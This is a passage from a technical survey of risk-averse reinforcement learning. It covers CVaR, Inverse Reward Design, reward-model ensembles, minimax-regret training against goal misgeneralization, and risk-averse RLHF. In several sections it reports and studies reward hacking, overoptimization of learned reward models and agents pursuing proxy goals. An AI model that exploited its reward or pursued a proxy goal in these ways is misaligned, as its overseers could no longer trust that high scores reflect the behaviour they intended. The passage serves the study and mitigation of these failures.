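Leaving out uncertainty from ignorance raised failures by 77% on flat ground and 65% on bumpy ground. That version still failed less than half as often as SAC, so most of the improvement came from applying CVaR to estimated randomness and from starting slowly. The cautious agents also ended up faster than SAC. Stachowicz and Levine suggest this is because frequent failures make the average return harder for a critic to learn. However, speed fell sharply when α was 0.05 or less.

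On the real car, RACER had two failures during training and reached 3.32 m/s, while SAC had four and reached 2.92 m/s. Neither of RACER's failures happened above 2 m/s. With so few failures, the experiment shows only that the method works outside a simulator. The method also needs actions known to be safe from the start, such as driving slowly.

Every failure here lowered the reward. Critics trained on a reward that omits a harm will agree that the harm costs nothing.

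### The written reward as evidence

The robot can be unsure about the reward as well as the hall. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. Leike and colleagues found this Bayesian method promising.

Suppose nobody else is in the hall, but a vase stands in the way and the robot knocks it over on every crossing. The written reward is still 10. The robot believes there is a 5% chance that the designer would subtract 30 for the vase.

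| Route | Vase doesn't matter (95%) | Vase is worth 30 (5%) | Average | CVaR at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 10 | −20 | 8.5 | −5 |
| Detour | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The numbers are the same as in the original collision example, so a risk-neutral robot breaks the vase and a cautious one takes the detour. Caution now protects against a harm that the written reward omits. In the collision example, 5% of crossings went wrong, but here the 5% is the probability that every crossing does harm rather than none.

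An agent that is uncertain about the reward still needs a risk measure to act cautiously. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising the average over candidate rewards is the same as planning with the average reward. With the average reward, the robot here would lose 1.5 points for the vase, which isn't enough to change its route.

The protection also requires at least one candidate reward that gives vases a nonzero value. If every candidate gives them a value of zero, crossing the hall returns 10 under all of them, and the robot crosses it at any α.

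#### Where the probabilities come from

In Inverse Reward Design, each reward function is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of grass cells on a route. The designer is assumed to test the written reward in a training environment. The model makes a written reward w̃ more likely if the behaviour it produces there scores well under the true weights w:

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(m · w·φ(w̃)),

where φ(w̃) is the average feature count of an agent that follows w̃ in training, and m measures how reliable the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives

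P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(m · w·φ(w̃)) / K(w),

where K(w) adds up the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written.

If the training building had no vase, the vase count is zero whatever the designer wrote. The vase's weight then drops out of both exponentials, so the omission gives the robot no evidence and its belief stays at the 5% it started with.

If the vase stood in the training hall, leaving it out of the reward is evidence that the designer doesn't care about it. If the designer could either include a 30-point penalty or leave it out, and m = 0.1, a designer who doesn't care about the vase leaves the penalty out with probability 0.55, since it would only cause a needless detour. A designer who values the vase at 30 points leaves it out with probability 0.057, because the robot would then break the vase in training. The robot's 5% belief that the designer values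 the vase drops to about 0.5%, the hall's CVaR at α = 0.1 rises to about 8.4, and even a cautious robot goes through the vase. The robot therefore treats the written reward as more reliable in situations like those the designer tested than in other situations.

Calculating K(w) exactly requires solving a planning problem for every reward the designer might have written, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it, either by sampling rewards or by treating the behaviour in training as if the designer had demonstrated it m times.

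#### Lava that the designer forgot

One test of the method used grid maps where a robot should reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the designer forgets that lava might exist. The test maps are 5% lava. In the simplest version, the robot has an indicator for each terrain, including lava. A robot that takes the written reward literally can drive across the lava. The cautious robot samples plausible reward weights and plans for the worst of them. Because the training map has no lava, any weight on lava fits it equally well, so some samples penalise lava heavily and the robot goes around it.

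In a second version, two sensors give matching readings for every cell in training, but in the test lava registers as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. A literal robot whose reward relies on the first sensor heads for the lava. The cautious robot looks for a cell that registers as the target on both.

Two harder versions remove the indicators and give the robot 50 noisy measurements of each cell. The cautious robot avoided lava about as well as in the simplest version when the designer fitted the reward directly to those measurements. All the methods did much worse when the reward used the output of a classifier whose only labels were dirt, grass and target, partly because the classifier could label lava as the target.

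Adding a constant to all of one candidate's returns can change the robot's choice when it plans for the worst candidate, but not when it averages over candidates. The constant doesn't change how that candidate ranks the routes, but it can change which candidate gives the lowest return. Suppose the candidate that penalizes breaking the vase gives every route 100 extra points. The hall then returns 10 or 80, and the detour returns 8 or 108. The worst cases are 10 and 8, so the robot takes the hall and breaks the vase.

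The candidates therefore need a common reference point. One option is to give the starting state a value of zero under every candidate, so that a very uncertain robot tries to stay where it is. Another is to give the average behaviour in training a value of zero, so that the robot falls back on what it would have done there. The second worked best in a preliminary comparison, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps.

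The method makes the robot avoid good surprises as well as bad ones, so it would avoid a pot of gold that the designer never mentioned just as it avoids the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer about uncertain cases will be essential. They also warn that the method can't work well unless some candidate reward comes close to the true one. For example, if the features were each cell's colour values, probably no weighted sum of them would express what the designer thinks of lava.

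### Learned reward models

Developers of language models often use a learned reward instead of writing one by hand. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model trains to score well on it. A penalty, β times the relative entropy between the new model and the original one, discourages large changes. If training goes too far, the score keeps rising while the responses get worse, a problem known as overoptimization. This happens because the language model has moved towards responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, and the reward model's scores are least reliable for such responses.

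Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, treat a response's score r as uncertain, with distribution p, and ask which single number should replace it. They bring back the opponent who pays to change the odds, here at a price of β times the relative entropy of the new distribution Q from p:

r̃ = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β·H(Q|p) }.

To find the minimum, let M = E_p[exp(−r/β)], and let Q* be the distribution that results from multiplying p by exp(−r/β)/M. Taking logarithms gives r = −β log M − β log(Q*/p). Substituting this for r in the braces gives

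E_Q[r] + β·H(Q|p) = −β log M + β·H(Q|Q*).

Relative entropy is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The opponent's best choice is therefore Q*, and the effective reward is

r̃ = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)],

which is the entropic risk measure with λ = 1/β.

Three common ways of combining several reward models turn out to be special cases. For large β, the formula expands to

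r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β) + …,

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the scores. As β grows, only the mean remains. As β approaches zero, the lowest score gets all the weight, which gives the worst case. If the scores follow a bell curve, the expansion stops after the second term, so the mean minus a multiple of the variance is exact.

The variance rule can be far off when the distribution of scores has a different shape. Suppose 19 of 20 reward models give a response 10 and one gives it −20, so the mean is again 8.5.

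| β | Effective reward | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.27 | 8.29 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 6.4 |
| 1 | −17.0 | −12.9 |
| 0.5 | −18.5 | −34.3 |

The variance rule is too lenient at β = 10 and too harsh at β = 0.5, where its result falls below the lowest score any model gave. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it for small groups of models, because the shape of a distribution is hard to estimate from a few scores, and with five models even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%. They use the same β for the opponent and the training penalty for simplicity, but a developer can set the two separately.

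#### Groups of reward models

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) had introduced these three rules and compared them using a separate "gold" reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. Using a group of reward models, called an ensemble, almost always gave better results than using a single one.

The first test used best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N responses and the program keeps the one with the highest score. Overoptimization didn't appear with the worst-case or variance rule, but it did with the mean when 25% of the training labels were noisy. In a language model trained with PPO, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but removed it completely only when combined with a small relative-entropy penalty. At every penalty size, both rules did at least as well as a single reward model by the end of training.

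Training and running several large models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes an ensemble that needs less, in which three small output layers share one network. Over three training runs, this ensemble reduced the late drop in gold score that appeared with standard PPO.

A single reward model can also predict a whole distribution of rewards. As Hahami and colleagues describe, Dorka's 2024 method learns this distribution by quantile regression and trains the language model on its lower quantiles. If the predicted scores for a response run from −2 to 6, a low quantile may be close to −2, so training favors a response with steady scores around 3. The risks this protects against depend on what the spread represents. A quantile model learns the variation in its training data, such as disagreement between annotators, but its predicted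 spread for an unfamiliar kind of response is a guess.

#### Penalising unfamiliar responses

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measure unfamiliarity directly. They train a small network on typical responses to predict the reward model's internal features. The prediction error is low for similar responses and higher for unusual ones, much like the novelty signal that Schubert and colleagues used to set α. They subtract a multiple of this error from each response's score before picking the best of N.

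They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They tested it on GSM8K, on the harder problems of MATH-500, and on BigBench-Hard, which covers other kinds of reasoning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Best N" is the highest accuracy at any N up to 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K, best N | GSM8K, N = 512 | MATH-500, N = 512 | BigBench-Hard, N = 512 |
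|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Unfamiliarity penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised accuracy at N = 512 by 9.6 percentage points. Yu and colleagues report a relative gain of 15.5%, which compares the combined method at its best N with the reward model at N = 512.

In the other two columns, choosing the most typical response and ignoring the reward model's scores gave better results than combining typicality with the scores, so using the scores made the results worse on those problems. On BigBench-Hard, subtracting the penalty recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

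The predictor also has to be imperfect. Larger predictors matched the features more closely but led to lower accuracy, because they also predicted the features of unusual responses well. Predicting the features of a random network worked much worse, reaching at most 74.9% accuracy at N = 512 on GSM8K. All of these results come from one 3-billion-parameter language model and mainly from one reward model.

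### Errors that every model shares

The main objection to ensembles is that disagreement reveals only the errors that the members make differently. Suppose model i gives a response the score

r* + s + eᵢ,

where r* is its true value, s is an error that all the models share, and eᵢ is the model's own error. Adding a constant to every score adds the same constant to the mean, the worst case, CVaR and the effective reward r̃. Every one of these rules therefore passes on s in full, and training favours responses with a large s. If the annotators all overrate long answers, twenty models trained on their comparisons will agree that a long answer is good.

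Hahami and colleagues cite Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but that their members can fail in the same ways. Using the ensemble's worst-case estimate can even do worse than using its mean if the ensemble is small or its members are too similar. Ensembles that save compute by sharing most of one network seem especially prone to this.

The members of an ensemble can also make similar predictions on inputs unlike any in their training data. Löhr and colleagues trained image classifiers on blood cells and then tested them on other medical images. An ensemble of ten networks should have been more uncertain about a retina than about a blood cell, but it was in only about 7% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. On everyday photographs, the same kind of ensemble scored 91 to 97%. These were classifiers, not reward models, but they had the weakness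 described in the objection.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, states the underlying assumption that the average error in the reward is no larger than some function that rises with the measured uncertainty. This assumption can fail when annotators share an error, because the error can be large where the measured uncertainty is small. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking, but the annotators were simulated, so the result provides little evidence about errors that real people share.

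One reply is to measure the amount of relevant data instead of the disagreement between models. Löhr and colleagues widen their credal set when few training examples resemble the current one, and this method picked out the retina images in 99.5% of comparisons. Yu and colleagues' penalty works similarly and can flag a strange response even if every reward model scores it highly. Inverse Reward Design also avoids relying on disagreement between trained models, because it keeps every candidate reward that would have led to the same behaviour in training.

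Another approach is to limit how far training can change the language model. The relative-entropy penalty keeps the model near responses that the reward model has learned to score, and Coste and colleagues needed it even with an ensemble of reward models. A developer can also send uncertain cases to a person or a stronger model.

These replies address errors about unfamiliar responses, but not mistakes that annotators make consistently about ordinary ones. For example, annotators may overrate long, confident, wrong answers, which may be typical responses. More comparisons from the same people would reduce the reward model's uncertainty about these answers without correcting their scores. Correcting them would require data from a better judge.

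### Is the reward still fixed?

All these methods leave the written or learned reward unchanged, but the agent no longer judges its behaviour by that reward alone. This avoids a proven limitation of law-invariant risk measures, which never favour the more careful of two policies with the same returns. For example, steering round a plant and knocking it over both return 10 under the written reward. Under a candidate reward that values the plant at 30 points, they return 10 and −20, so a risk measure that covers the candidates can give them different values.

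Whether this amounts to a new reward depends on where the program applies the risk measure. The effective reward r̃ is a new reward, because it gives each response one number and ordinary training then maximises the average. The robot also has a new reward if it takes the worst candidate separately at every step. If it takes the worst candidate for a whole route, there may be no step-by-step reward that gives the same result.

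Suppose a route breaks both a vase and a plant, and the designer values one of them at 30 points but the robot doesn't know which. The whole route returns −20 under either candidate reward, so that is its worst case. Taking the worst case at each step instead penalises both breakages and gives −50, a return the route doesn't have under either candidate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues nevertheless found the step-by-step version much more reliable at avoiding lava. They suspect this is because they used a limited sample of weights. The whole-route version needs one sampled candidate that penalises every kind of bad terrain, while the step-by-step version can use a different candidate for each.

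The designer still has to supply the candidate rewards. For the robot, this means including vases among the features that might matter and giving some probability to the possibility that the owner values them highly. This is less work than setting the right penalty, because the designer doesn't need to know whether the owner cares about vases or how much. But a designer who never thinks of locked doors will leave them out of the candidates, just as they would have left them out of a single reward, unless the features are general enough to cover them.

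## Training on the situations where the agent does worst

Even a reward that omits nothing can teach an agent the wrong goal if the training situations are too much alike. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) describe a mouse that earns a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. In nearly every training maze the cheese is in the top-left corner, so a mouse that always runs to the corner earns almost as much as one that looks for the cheese. If the cheese is later moved, the corner-seeking mouse still finds its way through the maze, but goes to the corner instead of the cheese.

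Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) defines it as an agent still acting capably in a changed environment but earning little reward because it appears to pursue a different goal. DeepMind (2022) describes an agent that had to visit spheres in the right order and learned during training to follow an expert that did so. When the researchers replaced the expert with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too, although it could observe its negative rewards.

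In both examples, the reward function scores what the designer wants, so there is no specification gap. However, training contains too few situations in which the true goal and the other goal, called the proxy goal, require different behaviour. Giving those situations more weight would help, but the designer usually doesn't know which proxy goal the agent will learn or which situations would reveal it.

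### Average return, worst-case return and regret

The literature calls each training situation a level. Let V(π; θ) be the expected return of policy π in level θ. The regret of π in that level is its shortfall from the best return attainable there:

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ).

A trainer can then choose between three objectives:

- Maximise the average of V(π; θ) over the training levels.
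- Maximise the lowest V(π; θ) over all levels.
- Minimise the highest G(π; θ) over all levels. This is minimax regret.

If the cheese is in the corner in 99% of training mazes, the corner-seeking mouse gets an average return of 0.99 and the cheese-seeking mouse gets 1, ignoring discounting. This difference of 0.01 puts little pressure on the mouse to learn the right goal.

Planning for the level with the lowest return fails as soon as some level is impossible. Suppose there are two mazes, one where walls make the cheese unreachable and another where the cheese is reachable but away from the corner.

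| Policy | Return, cheese walled off | Return, cheese within reach | Lowest return | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to the corner | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Run to the cheese | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both policies have the same lowest return, so this objective does not favour the cheese-seeking mouse. In the walled-off maze, every policy has a regret of 0 because nothing better is possible. The highest regret therefore comes from the solvable maze, where the two policies differ.

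Abdel Sadek and colleagues confirmed the problem by training agents on the levels with the lowest returns. For most training mixtures, about 80% of the mazes the program stored for training were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of randomly generated mazes with the cheese in the corner. The agents did badly even in ordinary mazes, probably because they rarely received reward to learn from.

CVaR over levels has a milder form of this weakness. Suppose 18% of mazes are unsolvable, 1% have the cheese elsewhere, and the rest have it in the corner. At any α up to 0.18, both mice have a CVaR of 0. At α = 0.5, the cheese-seeking mouse has a CVaR of 0.64 and the corner-seeking mouse 0.62, which is only twice the 0.01 difference in their average returns. Ranking whole episodes by return, as Markowitz and colleagues do, also puts the unsolvable mazes at the bottom.

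### What a small average loss allows

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove one theorem about average return and another about regret. Both allow for training that stops slightly short of the best policy, by a margin δ.

They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal there for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best true return by more than C. Let q be the share of C-distinguishing levels in training and q′ the larger share after deployment, with all other levels non-distinguishing. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and q ≤ δ, there is a policy π, optimal for the proxy goal after deployment, such that

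V(π; training) ≥ V*(training) − δ, but V(π; deployment) < V*(deployment) − q′C.

Here V* is the best attainable average return under the true reward.

The proof constructs such a policy, which pursues the proxy goal in every level. It loses nothing by doing so in non-distinguishing levels, but in distinguishing levels it pursues the goal in a way that loses more than C, which the definition guarantees is possible. Its loss in any level is at most 1, so its average loss in training is at most q, and hence at most δ. After deployment it loses more than C in a share q′ of levels, so its average loss is above q′C.

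For the mouse, a training share of 1% and a margin of 2% satisfy the condition. If every maze after deployment is distinguishing with C = 0.9, the corner-seeking mouse loses more than 0.9 on average, even though it qualified as nearly optimal in training.

The theorem shows that misgeneralization can happen, not that it will. Which policy training finds also depends on what the network learns most easily. A smaller margin δ helps, because a policy within δ of the best average return can have an average regret of at most δ/q in the distinguishing levels. To keep this bound below 0.1 when q is 0.001, training would have to get within 0.0001 of the best average return.

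### What a small worst-case regret guarantees

The second theorem concerns policies that come within δ of the lowest attainable worst-case regret. If

max over θ of G(π; θ) ≤ min over π′ of max over θ of G(π′; θ) + δ,

then

V(π; deployment) ≥ V*(deployment) − δ.

The agent in this theorem observes which level it is in, so one policy can act optimally, with a regret of 0, in every level. The minimum on the right of the condition is therefore 0, so π has a regret of at most δ in every level. π's average shortfall after deployment is the average of its regrets in the levels it meets there, so it is also at most δ, which proves the theorem.

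This argument does not depend on the proxy goal or the share q, so the guarantee covers every proxy goal and every mixture of levels from the same space, including mixtures nobody anticipated. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy within δ of optimal on every possible mixture must meet the regret condition.

However, the theorem assumes that training has already brought worst-case regret within a small margin, which is difficult. The mouse could fail completely in 2% of mazes and still meet a margin of 0.02 on average return, but failing completely in even one maze would break the same margin on worst-case regret. The trainer also has to find the levels with the highest regret. If the levels it finds have regret up to η below the true maximum, the bound on the shortfall grows from δ to δ + η.

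Hidden information also weakens the guarantee. Suppose some mazes end in two closed boxes, only one of which contains cheese, and the mouse may open only one. Its worst-case regret in these mazes is at least 0.5, compared with a mouse that knew which box to open. If it also has a regret of 0.5 in ordinary mazes, where it could have had 0, improving there wouldn't lower its worst-case regret, so the objective doesn't reward the improvement. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to a refinement by Beukman and colleagues (2024) that can fix this by continuing to reduce regret in the other levels.

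The same amount of regret can also be harmless or harmful. A delivery robot that earns 5 where it could have earned 10 has a regret of 5. A robot that earns −5 in a building where it could have earned 0 by staying at its depot has the same regret, but it has made things worse. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object that comparing performance with the optimum cannot distinguish missed benefits from damage. They propose comparing it with the value attained when nobody deploys an agent, and counting anything lower as detrimental.

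### Finding levels with high regret

Training for minimax regret needs an adversary, a program that looks for levels where the current policy has high regret. This adversary can use any level it can generate, whereas CVaR's imaginary opponent is limited to outcomes that are already possible. Methods that adapt the training levels in this way belong to unsupervised environment design, which Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020.

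Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared three training methods, all of which update the policy with PPO:

- Domain randomization draws a fresh batch of levels from a fixed mixture for each update. It is the ordinary way to train for average return.
- Robust prioritized level replay (PLR) keeps a store of up to 4,096 levels. In some rounds it draws new levels, estimates the agent's regret in them, and keeps those with the highest estimates. In other rounds it trains the agent on stored levels and updates their estimates.
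- ACCEL does the same but also makes copies of the levels it has just used for training, with 12 small random changes, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting position. It stores the copies with high estimated regret.

In the main experiments, ACCEL's changes to a level could not move the cheese relative to the corner or the dish, or alter the numbers of keys and chests. ACCEL could therefore make more versions of distinguishing levels it had already found, but it could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

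Estimating regret is difficult because it requires knowing the best attainable return. The practical estimator takes the highest return the agent has earned in the level and subtracts its current average there. The exact estimator uses the true maximum instead, which a search algorithm calculates. The calculation was easy for the cheese mazes, where the best policy follows a shortest path, but the task with keys and chests required checking 21,600 possible collection orders per level.

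The practical estimator depends on the agent sometimes succeeding by accident. Suppose the shortest path to the cheese takes 21 steps. With γ = 0.999, the best return is about 0.98. If the mouse has never reached that cheese, its exact regret is 0.98, but the practical estimate is 0 − 0 = 0, the same as for an impossible maze. If the mouse reaches the cheese by accident even once, after 100 steps, the record becomes 0.91. The estimate is then about 0.91 whenever the mouse ignores the cheese, so the maze is likely to stay in the store.

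Earlier methods find the reference return differently. PAIRED, Dennis and colleagues' original algorithm, trains a second agent and compares its return with the first agent's. FARR trains a new policy on each level it evaluates. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that FARR's method takes a lot of computation and that PAIRED's estimate can be poor when its second agent gets no signal to learn from.

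### How rare the distinguishing levels can be

The experiments used three tasks on a 13-by-13 grid:

- In Cheese in the Corner, distinguishing levels put the cheese in a random place.
- In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese usually lies on a dish, and distinguishing levels separate the two. Reaching the dish ends the episode.
- In Keys and Chests, the mouse needs a key to open each chest, and only chests earn reward. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is sensible. Distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so collecting every key wastes time.

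Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. After training, they tested the agents on distinguishing levels. They also checked that agents with low returns on those levels still did well in ordinary levels and pursued the proxy goal, so that general incompetence couldn't explain the results.

Agents trained with domain randomization misgeneralized in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests until about 10% of training levels were distinguishing. In Cheese on a Dish, they generalized correctly from about 1%. The regret-based methods needed fewer distinguishing levels in most cases. In Cheese in the Corner, agents trained with PLR or ACCEL generalized correctly at 1% with either estimator, and some versions did so at lower percentages.

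ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three tasks at every positive share tested. At the lowest share, a program that draws 256 levels per batch would draw only about 16 distinguishing mazes during the 200 million training steps of the cheese tasks. ACCEL can still learn from so few because it keeps them and makes more like them. PLR with the practical estimator was the least robust of the regret-based methods overall.

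In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the practical estimator did worse than domain randomization. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so the mouse seldom earns a high return there by accident. Its highest recorded return therefore stays low, and the adversary underestimates the mouse's regret. As a result, the adversary did not raise the share of distinguishing levels, although it did in the other tasks. ACCEL's extra flexibility apparently made matters worse by giving the adversary more ways to follow a wrong estimate.

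Regret-based training roughly doubled the running time, from 40 to 80 minutes in the cheese tasks, because it runs extra episodes to score levels. In Cheese on a Dish with 0.1% distinguishing levels, agents given longer ordinary training with domain randomization gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. At lower shares, they still did worse after 1,500 million steps than agents trained with most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

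The thresholds shouldn't be applied to other tasks. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent's observation repeated the dish's position six times, which made the dish easier to learn than the cheese. With no repetition, all the methods were fairly robust even at small shares. More repetition made domain randomization much more likely to misgeneralize but had little effect on the regret-based results. Even some good agents missed the cheese in particular places when the researchers moved it through 122 positions in one maze.

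In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found similar effects of how easily an agent can learn a feature. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given shape and colour, then tested them on 276 pairs of objects. Some agents were trained in one stage and others in two stages with different targets. Shape usually influenced the agents' later choices more than colour did. Preferences from the first stage also persisted after the second, even for features the second target lacked.

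If this holds for the mouse, adding distinguishing mazes at the end of training may not fully remove its preference for the corner. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) reports related evidence from language models. A reward tied to an answer's position shifted the models' behaviour, and further unbiased training reversed the shift unevenly. A regret-based adversary can supply the distinguishing mazes from the start of training, as soon as its estimates identify them.

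### Better estimates of regret

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, try to remove the need for a lucky success. Their estimator uses the agent's learned value function, which predicts the return still to come from each state. In a deterministic level with accurate predictions,

regret ≥ max over t of {reward up to step t + predicted return from step t} − predicted return at the start.

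Suppose an agent predicts a return of 0.3 at the start of a maze, picks up a key, and then predicts 0.8. Even if it never opens the door, it has shown that 0.8 was attainable from the start, so its regret is at least 0.5. The full estimator averages similar comparisons over the episode.

They tested the new estimator in mazes with a locked door, where only a few of the randomly generated levels require the key. PLR with older estimators did extremely poorly on test mazes that required the key, while PLR with the new one did much better. The best results came from combining the new estimator with a generator that builds each maze while the agent explores it. This combination's lead grew with maze size, though training took about four times as long.

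These experiments measured whether agents could solve hard mazes but didn't test whether they had learned the right goal. A learned value function may overestimate how well the agent can do on impossible levels, so the program gives a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved. This could prevent the method from correcting a wrong goal. A mouse that always runs to the corner might never solve a maze with the cheese elsewhere, and the program would then discard a maze that could correct it. For the program to keep such mazes, the mouse would need to explore enough to find the cheese occasionally.

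*PACE* (2026) proposes choosing levels by how much the agent learns from them instead of by regret. High-regret levels can be too hard for the agent to learn from at its current stage, and the usual estimates of regret depend on errors in the value function. The change may make training more efficient, but the theorem about regret does not cover policies trained this way.

### When the rare levels are missing

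Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds only if the trainer can generate distinguishing levels and the reward is reliable in those levels.

When training contained no distinguishing levels, PLR could not find any and ACCEL's restricted changes could not create any. Once the researchers let ACCEL's changes move the cheese anywhere, it prevented misgeneralization with either estimator. The designer doesn't have to suspect that the mouse will run to the corner, but somebody has to write a generator that can put the cheese elsewhere, or the adversary cannot produce a distinguishing level. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows more generally that training in an environment where two goals cannot be distinguished may lead to goal misgeneralization.

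### When the reward is wrong in the rare levels

If the reward is wrong in the rare levels, regret-based training can make a specification gap worse. Suppose one building in a hundred has a hall full of potted plants that the reward doesn't account for. The robot can drive through them or take a detour.

| Route | Return under the written reward | Regret | Return under the designer's reward | Regret |
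|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall, through the plants | 10 | 0 | −20 | 28 |
| Detour | 8 | 2 | 8 | 0 |

Suppose the robot has learned to avoid anything green. This lowers its average return by only 0.02, so ordinary training may not correct it, and the plants survive. An adversary that uses the written reward calculates a regret of 2 in this building, which may be the highest of any building. It trains the robot there until the robot drives through the plants. The theorem still holds, but it now guarantees near-optimal behaviour under the written reward even in the buildings where that reward is wrong.

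The harmful pressure arises when protecting the plants reduces the robot's reward. If the robot could steer round them without losing reward, both ways of crossing would have zero regret.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the true goal as uncertain in rare levels. One way would be to calculate regret under several candidate rewards, like those in Inverse Reward Design. If the candidates are the two rewards in the table, the worst-case regret is 28 for driving through the plants and 2 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour.

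Adding a constant to every return under one candidate doesn't affect this method, though it can affect planning for the candidate with the lowest return. The candidates' scales still matter. Multiplying every return under the written reward by 100 would raise the detour's worst-case regret from 2 to 200, and the robot would drive through the plants.

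## Risk-averse training of language models

For a language model, prompts take the place of mazes, and each response is an episode. The model writes a response one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. A reward model gives the finished text a score r, and the usual penalty, with weight β, keeps the language model from drifting too far from its starting point, the reference model. With the penalty included, the reward for a response y to a prompt x is

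G = r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)),

where π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model. A response that has become twice as likely loses 0.69β. Averaged over responses, the deduction is β times the relative entropy, and standard training maximises the average of G.

Only the prompt and the model's choice of tokens are random here. Adding a given token to a text always produces the same longer text, and the reward model always gives that text the same score. A bad outcome therefore comes from either an unlucky response or a hard prompt.

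### Worst responses or hardest prompts

A trainer can take the worst fraction α of responses to each prompt and average the results over prompts, or pool all prompt-response pairs and take the worst fraction α of the pool. These two methods can rank models differently. In this example, half the prompts are ordinary, half are hostile, and α is 0.1.

| Model | Score on ordinary prompts | Score on hostile prompts | Worst tenth per prompt, averaged | Worst tenth of all pairs |
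|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | always 10 | always −6 | 2 | −6 |
| B | 10, but 2 in a tenth of responses | always −4 | −1 | −4 |

A scores higher than B on the per-prompt measure because B is sometimes rude to ordinary users, but B scores higher on the pooled measure. The worst outcomes that the pooled measure counts all come from hostile prompts, so B would still score −4 if it were rude to ordinary users every time.

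Pooling makes sense if the serious harm happens on the hostile prompts. But if no response to a hostile prompt can score above −4, B already scores as high as it can on those prompts, and the pooled tail contains nothing it can improve. Unsolvable mazes caused the same problem for training on the lowest returns.

### Training on the lowest-scoring pairs

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) modifies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which tunes a language model against a reward model trained on human preferences. In each round of the modified method, Risk-Averse RLHF, the language model writes one response to each of 128 prompts. The method pools these prompt-response pairs and uses only the lowest-scoring ones for an ordinary PPO update, which approximates the exact CVaR gradient.

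The program decides how many pairs to keep using a schedule adapted from Greenberg and colleagues' soft risk schedule. On a movie-review task, α was 0.4 and training lasted 194 rounds. The program used all 128 pairs for the first 30 rounds, then steadily fewer until it reached 52 in round 185. The intended risk level therefore applied only to the last ten rounds, and the average update used about 73% of its batch. Starting from a model already trained on positive text also helps against blindness to success, because the model produces some good responses from the start.

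Chaudhary and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of text, with existing classifiers as reward models:

- Given up to 64 tokens of a movie review, the model writes up to 48 more and earns reward for positive sentiment.
- Given up to 8 tokens of a comment from a Wikipedia discussion page, it writes up to 32 more and earns reward for avoiding toxic language.
- Given up to 32 tokens of web text, it writes 32 more, again avoiding toxic language.

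The experiments used GPT-2 (117 million parameters) for all three tasks and also GPT-J (6 billion) for the reviews. Each row of the table shows one training run. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a given text, so lower is better.

| Model and training | Average score | Score on the hardest prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 on web text, ordinary RLHF | 4.29 | 2.44 | 147.3 |
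| GPT-2 on web text, risk-averse | 4.58 | 2.83 | 155.2 |
| GPT-J on reviews, ordinary RLHF | 1.01 | −1.51 | 22.1 |
| GPT-J on reviews, risk-averse | 1.24 | −1.11 | 23.0 |

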